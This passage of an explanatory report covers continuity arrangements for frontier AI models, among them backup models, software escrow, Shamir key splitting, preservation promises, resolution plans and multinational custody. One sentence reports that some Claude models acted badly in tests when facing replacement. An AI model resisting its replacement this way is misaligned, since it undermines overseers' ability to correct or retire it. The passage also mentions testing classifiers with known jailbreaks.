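For continuity, this favours a different model as the backup. A different model need not be worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews the finding that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Suppose that, of the 5 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, 2 percentage points come from events that would stop every American model and the other 3 from events that concern only Claude. With another American developer's model as the backup, the chance of losing both would be about 3.6 per cent. That is lower than with two or even three copies of Claude, and this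 backup gives thieves no extra place to steal Claude. The hospital would have to test its procedures on both models.

Even then the backup would not be fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested many models on the same questions and found that when two were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two related models from Meta did so 97 per cent of the time. Such agreement was more common between models with the same developer or basic design, and between more accurate models. Two leading models may therefore share more mistakes than we would expect from their different names.

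### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas treat c as fixed, but a new holder can make a common shutdown more likely, as Amazon may have done when it raised concerns about Fable 5. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or because the government asked. In the worked case, if a third holder raised c from 5 to 6 per cent, the risk of losing service would rise from 5.95 to 6.09 per cent, so three copies would protect customers slightly less well than two would.

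Holders may also prepare less if they expect others to step in. Google has less reason to train staff to run Claude without Anthropic if it assumes that Amazon will do so. This effect would cancel the benefit of a third copy only if it more than doubled each holder's chance of failing, from 10 to about 22 per cent.

Scott Sagan described similar effects among guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warning that adding guards could make a site less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security system with a growing number of guards and supported two of Sagan's three explanations for this.

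Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the conclusion depends heavily on unmeasured assumptions. In one of Sagan's examples, each new guard subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness, and the force becomes useless at six guards. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness never falls to zero. More guards also make it possible to require two people for every critical task, which protects against a single traitor. A large cloud company can apply that rule to its staff more easily than a small one, but adding a third holder of the weights does not help the first two apply it.

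Thieves and saboteurs don't act at random either. Bunn points out that intelligent attackers may think of something the designers missed. Attackers can look for the least secure holder, or wait until a bankrupt developer has lost its security staff. Using a single value of s for every site and every year leaves out both dangers.

The formulas don't handle capture well, because a captured copy still answers requests and would count as a success. If each of three holders independently had a 2 per cent chance of capture, the probability that at least one would be captured is 5.88 per cent, which is the relevant figure if a single captured copy is enough to spy on a whole population. The probability that all three would be captured is only 0.0008 per cent, which matters if the public needs one uncaptured copy to compare with the others.

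There is also no good evidence for the values of q, c or s. No frontier developer has gone bankrupt, and one suspension in June 2026 is not enough to estimate how often governments will order more. Bunn had similarly little data about guards, and proposed collecting it from the mock attacks that American nuclear plants already had to undergo. A cloud company could likewise try to run Claude for a week without Anthropic's help, which would give customers some evidence about q, and hired intruders could test s. The guards always knew when a mock attack was coming, and a cloud company would also know about its test in advance. No such test could show what Amazon would do if the US government ordered it to stop running Claude.

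## Arrangements that try to keep both continuity and control

A spare copy adds less danger if nobody can use it until the developer has failed. Escrow and split keys are meant to prevent earlier use. Other arrangements leave the weights where they are and prepare a regulator, another operator or the customers for the developer's failure.

| Arrangement | Who keeps what | What triggers it, and who decides | Status in late 2026 |
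|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A paid agent keeps the model and the material needed to run it | Insolvency, end of support or serious breach of contract; the agent checks the claim | On sale to businesses; no public sign of a frontier developer using it |
| Split key | Several custodians each keep one share of a decryption key | A fixed number of custodians agree | Established method; only an idea for frontier weights |
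| Preservation promise | The developer keeps its own retired models | The developer chooses | Anthropic has made one |
| Resolution plan or step-in right | The developer keeps the weights until someone else takes over | A regulator, or a party named in a contract | In use for banks and some suppliers, not for frontier developers |
| Second developer's model | Each developer keeps its own weights | The customer switches | In use |
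| Multinational custody | Governments or laboratories in several countries | A vote under agreed rules | Only proposed |

### Escrow for models

Software escrow began with ordinary programs. A hospital that depends on a small company's booking system may worry that the company will close. The company therefore gives its source code to an escrow agent, who passes it to the hospital if the company fails.

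Codekeeper, which sells escrow services, has extended the idea to AI. According to Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, a deposit should include the weights, their version history, training data, credentials, prompts and the settings for running the model on other machines. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* lists three grounds for release: insolvency, discontinued support and a material breach of contract. Codekeeper checks a customer's request before releasing anything.

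Depositing the weights suits a small firm that has adapted a model with published weights. A firm that builds its product on Claude can't deposit Claude, because it never had the weights. Anthropic would have to make that deposit itself and include its serving software and classifiers. If it also included its training data and methods, a successor could repair the model and perhaps train the next one, but a thief could do the same. A more complete deposit is therefore more useful after a collapse and more harmful if stolen.

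A frontier developer also has too many customers for ordinary escrow. If the escrow agent sent Claude's weights to every hospital and software firm that had paid for the service, it would come close to publishing them. The contract would have to name one successor, such as a cloud company, to serve the developer's customers.

Codekeeper checks every month that the agreed parts of a deposit are present. On its more expensive plan, AI agents also rebuild the system from the deposit when the customer asks. Rebuilding is a much more informative test, because a complete set of files may still fail to run. For a frontier model, the tester would need to load the weights onto chips outside the developer's control, send a few thousand fixed requests, and compare the answers and speed with those of the live service. The tester should also try some known jailbreaks to see whether the classifiers work.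 Each test gives more people access to usable weights, so a developer would probably not want one every month.

Escrow helps most when the developer collapses. Even then, the hospital would lose its service while the successor rented chips, unless the hospital and the successor had arranged for the chips in advance. Codekeeper treats keeping the live system running as a separate job from keeping the deposit. The bankruptcy estate might also contest the release, although Section 365(n) can protect an escrow agreement attached to a licence.

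Capture would not trigger a release if the developer remained solvent and kept supporting its product. A customer might argue that a government's withdrawal order counts as discontinued support, but an American escrow agent would have to obey the same government. Fable 5 was also available again within eighteen days, probably before anyone could have settled a dispute about the wording.

*Safety cases we can check together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a different trigger. To let outsiders check old safety tests, developers would deposit an exact copy of each model they deploy and release it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models have overtaken it on every risk that developers track. Such a release would add little danger, but it would come late for continuity. It would mainly help customers who need that exact model, since others could already download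 something as capable.

### Splitting the key

An escrow agent can lose the weights or give in to pressure. A developer can reduce both risks by encrypting the deposit and dividing the key among several custodians, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). In a 3-of-5 arrangement, any three of the five custodians can restore the key, but two cannot.

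The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. Take a key of 7. The developer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and writes

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

The five custodians receive the values of f at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The key is the value at x = 0. The first three custodians can recover it by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. The second, third and fourth can recover it with different multipliers, by calculating 6 × 21 − 8 × 34 + 3 × 51 = 7.

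This simplified version leaks some information about the key. The second custodian can tell from the number 21 that the key is odd, because the terms added to the key at x = 2 are always even. Shamir's version prevents such leaks by keeping only the remainders after division by a large prime number. Two custodians who pool their shares then learn nothing about the key, because every possible key is consistent with those shares.

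If each custodian independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing its share, there is about a 0.86 per cent chance that three or more will lose theirs, making the key unrecoverable. If a thief has a 2 per cent chance of success with each custodian, the probability of stealing at least three shares is about 1 in 13,000. Five ordinary copies with the same security would give the thief a 9.6 per cent chance of getting the model. Requiring four custodians instead of three would make theft less likely, but would raise the chance of losing the key permanently to 8.1 per cent.

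These figures apply only while the weights stay encrypted. To serve the model, an operator has to decrypt the weights and load them onto chips, which exposes them to theft again. The custodians can't revoke access for someone who has copied the decrypted weights. A split key also doesn't protect the copies that Amazon and Google already run, which a thief would probably try to steal first.

After a collapse, any three of the five custodians could give the model to a new operator without waiting for the developer. They could also let investigators compare an old version with the one a captured developer was serving. A government that wanted to block either use would have to press three custodians instead of one, but if all five were American companies, a single US government order could bind them all. Whoever creates the shares must also destroy the original key, because anyone who secretly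 keeps it can bypass the custodians.

### Promises to keep retired models

Developers can also preserve models themselves. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

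Anthropic cited users' attachment to particular models, research on older models, and the possibility that models have experiences that matter morally. It also wanted to reduce a safety risk, because some Claude models had acted badly in tests when they faced replacement. Protecting customers from the company's failure was not among its reasons.

The firm commitment therefore ends if the company collapses, which is when it would be most useful. Anthropic goes slightly further in Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character it wants the model to have. It writes there that it will "try to find a way" to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist, but allows for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them. An intention to try gives customers no rights and would not bind a buyer of the weights.

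Even so, thezvi considered the promise better than anything he had seen from other developers (*Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*). When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a friendly farewell on social media that OpenAI would keep the model's weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. He was not offering a plan for customers.

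Preserving a model also differs from keeping it in service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its app and to others who apply for API access. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic declined to promise the same for every model, because serving costs rise roughly in line with the number of models.

If a government ordered a developer to withdraw a model, the developer could restore it from preserved weights once officials relented, unless they had made the developer delete those weights. Customers would have no service in the meantime. Preservation offers even less protection against capture, because whoever takes over the developer also takes over its archive. Having an outside custodian hold the archive would fix much of this.

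### Resolution plans and step-in rights

A failed bank can't close for months while a court decides what to do with it, because its customers need their money to pay rent. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made large banks write *resolution plans*, which explain how officials could wind down a failed bank without interrupting its essential services. Officials also gained powers to replace a bank's managers and transfer its business to a buyer. Over a weekend in March 2023, the Bank of England used such powers to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1.

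An AI developer's plan could list the engineers who keep the service running, the computing contracts that must continue, the location of the weights and keys, and the company that would take over. It would also need a reserve to pay for running the service. At the spending rate in OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025, a six-month reserve would have been about $3.75 billion, much less than the cost of rescuing the whole company, because it would not pay for research.

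*Step-in rights* are contract terms that let a customer, lender or public authority temporarily run a failing supplier's service, using the supplier's equipment and staff. For example, a contract could let a regulator appoint AWS to operate Claude everywhere for ninety days while a bankruptcy court looked for a buyer. This would work only if enough of Anthropic's engineers stayed, so the plan would need to cover their pay.

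Neither EU nor UK financial regulators had applied these tools to a frontier developer by early December 2026. Both have started with the cloud companies. In November 2025 the EU's supervisors designated 19 technology providers as critical under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial firms manage technology risks. The 19 include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that Marc Andries, who helps direct this oversight, expects AI companies to qualify in future, though he gave no timetable.

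Designation would give regulators much less power than they have over a failing bank. Under DORA, a lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections, issue recommendations and in some circumstances impose penalties, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). It cannot use these powers to run a developer or release the developer's weights.

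Financial firms remain responsible for their own continuity. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that a July 2026 statement on frontier AI from the EU's supervisors put no new legal duties on developers. But DORA requires banks and insurers to include terms on disaster recovery, data transfer and termination in their contracts for technology services. A large bank might use those rules to get a proper exit plan from Anthropic.

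In July 2026, the UK Treasury named subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as its first *critical third parties*. Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed this but thought the government might later need to designate specific AI firms (Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*). The Treasury added five companies in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, but no frontier developer (The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*). It could add one later, because the law sets no limit on the number of critical third parties (HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, 2026).

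British banks already rely heavily on outside AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). But Britain's rules for critical third parties cover only the resilience of services to financial firms, so they would not protect a hospital (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). A regulator can ask Amazon how it would keep its servers running, but the answer gives customers limited assurance if Anthropic can still withdraw permission to serve Claude.

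*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes that the US government turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. This could keep the engineers, chips and research together, which a spare copy of the weights can't do. But it would also give one government control over the weights, the staff and decisions about who can use the models, which would make capture easier.

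The same danger applies to step-in rights if officials can use them whenever they claim a national need, as the Pentagon's threat to a solvent Anthropic shows. A court's finding of insolvency would be a safer trigger, because officials couldn't declare it themselves. Neither tool would help much with compelled withdrawal, since a government that has just ordered a model off the market is unlikely to take over the developer to keep it available.

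### A second copy or a second developer

Customers can also protect themselves by preparing to switch providers. A hospital that moves to a copy of Claude on another host can keep its prompts and procedures. Moving to another developer's model takes more work, but it also protects the hospital if Anthropic withdraws Claude from every host or a government order applies only to Claude.

There is little good evidence on how disruptive it is to switch models. The best-documented case involves ChatGPT users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. When OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day (*OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, The Decoder, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026)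 describes people who found the change much harder.

Most users therefore seem to have switched without much trouble. But we can infer little from this about a hospital's software, because a person using ChatGPT can rephrase a question when the new model misunderstands it. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available through its API at the time, so businesses that had built products on it did not yet have to switch.

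The Pentagon's removal of Claude is still unfinished after more than six months, which suggests that switching can be slow for organisations. Codekeeper, which sells escrow deposits, claims that a customer who loses an AI vendor without one faces "months of work". A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a hospital uses Claude in 30 procedures and each takes one employee four days to adapt and test, the move would take one employee 120 working days, or nearly six months, and four employees six weeks.

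The hospital could do most of that work before a crisis. The payments company Form3 runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. A hospital could send a small share of its routine requests to a second developer's model every day, which would reveal problems while Claude was still available. It would have to pay for two services and repeat its tests when either model changed. Unlike a second copy of Claude, this preparation would not increase the risk of theft in the break-even calculation.

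Switching could still fail if Anthropic collapsed and its customers all turned to OpenAI and Google in the same week, because those companies might not have enough chips to serve them. A second copy of Claude's weights at Amazon could run on the chips that already serve Claude there. Customers with urgent work would benefit from having both the copy and the option to switch, at least until the remaining developers had added capacity.

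Switching also helps against capture, but only for customers who notice it.

### Custody across several countries

A split key would withstand an order from the US government only if some of its custodians were abroad. For example, five governments could each keep an encrypted copy of a model and one share of its key, and any three could release the model to an operator they had chosen in advance. No government has announced such an arrangement for a frontier model.

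*AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in the *Journal of Democracy*, proposes a more ambitious arrangement, a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries that would develop safe AI and defences against dangerous AI. Bengio wanted several laboratories so that the failure or capture of one would not ruin the whole effort. His proposal concerns who should build such systems rather than who should store Anthropic's weights. But unlike a group of key custodians, a network of this kind would have the engineers to repair a model and train its successor.

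Either version could keep a model available after its developer collapsed. Bengio's network would do more against capture, because the other laboratories could keep working if one government took over its own laboratory. Both could in principle help if a government ordered a model withdrawn, as long as the operator was outside that country. But the US government would first have to let American weights leave the country, and it has little reason to help others keep running a model that it may later want to stop.

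Countries have accepted shared custody of dangerous material before. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan to supply countries that lose their normal source of reactor fuel for reasons outside their control. Inspectors can weigh uranium and check where it has gone, but they would have much more trouble proving that a government had not kept a secret copy of model weights, which fit on a hard drive.

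Security is a serious objection to keeping usable weights at five laboratories, because thieves would have five places to try and each host government could order its own staff to hand over a copy. Storing only encrypted files and key shares would be much safer, but that protection would end as soon as three governments released the model.

Shared control could also be slow. Five governments in different time zones would struggle to act within four hours, as AWS did on Fable 5, especially if they had to judge a disputed jailbreak. To act faster, they could let technical officers suspend a model for three days while ministers decided.

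The five governments might also fail to agree, so it matters whether a model runs by default. If a model stays off until three of the five vote to run it, three governments can deprive everyone of it by withholding their votes. A dangerous model can keep running while they argue if stopping it takes three votes. The founders could set different defaults for different models, so that one that drafts letters stays on and one that can break into power stations stays off. They would need to choose before the first crisis, because afterwards each government would know which default favoured it.
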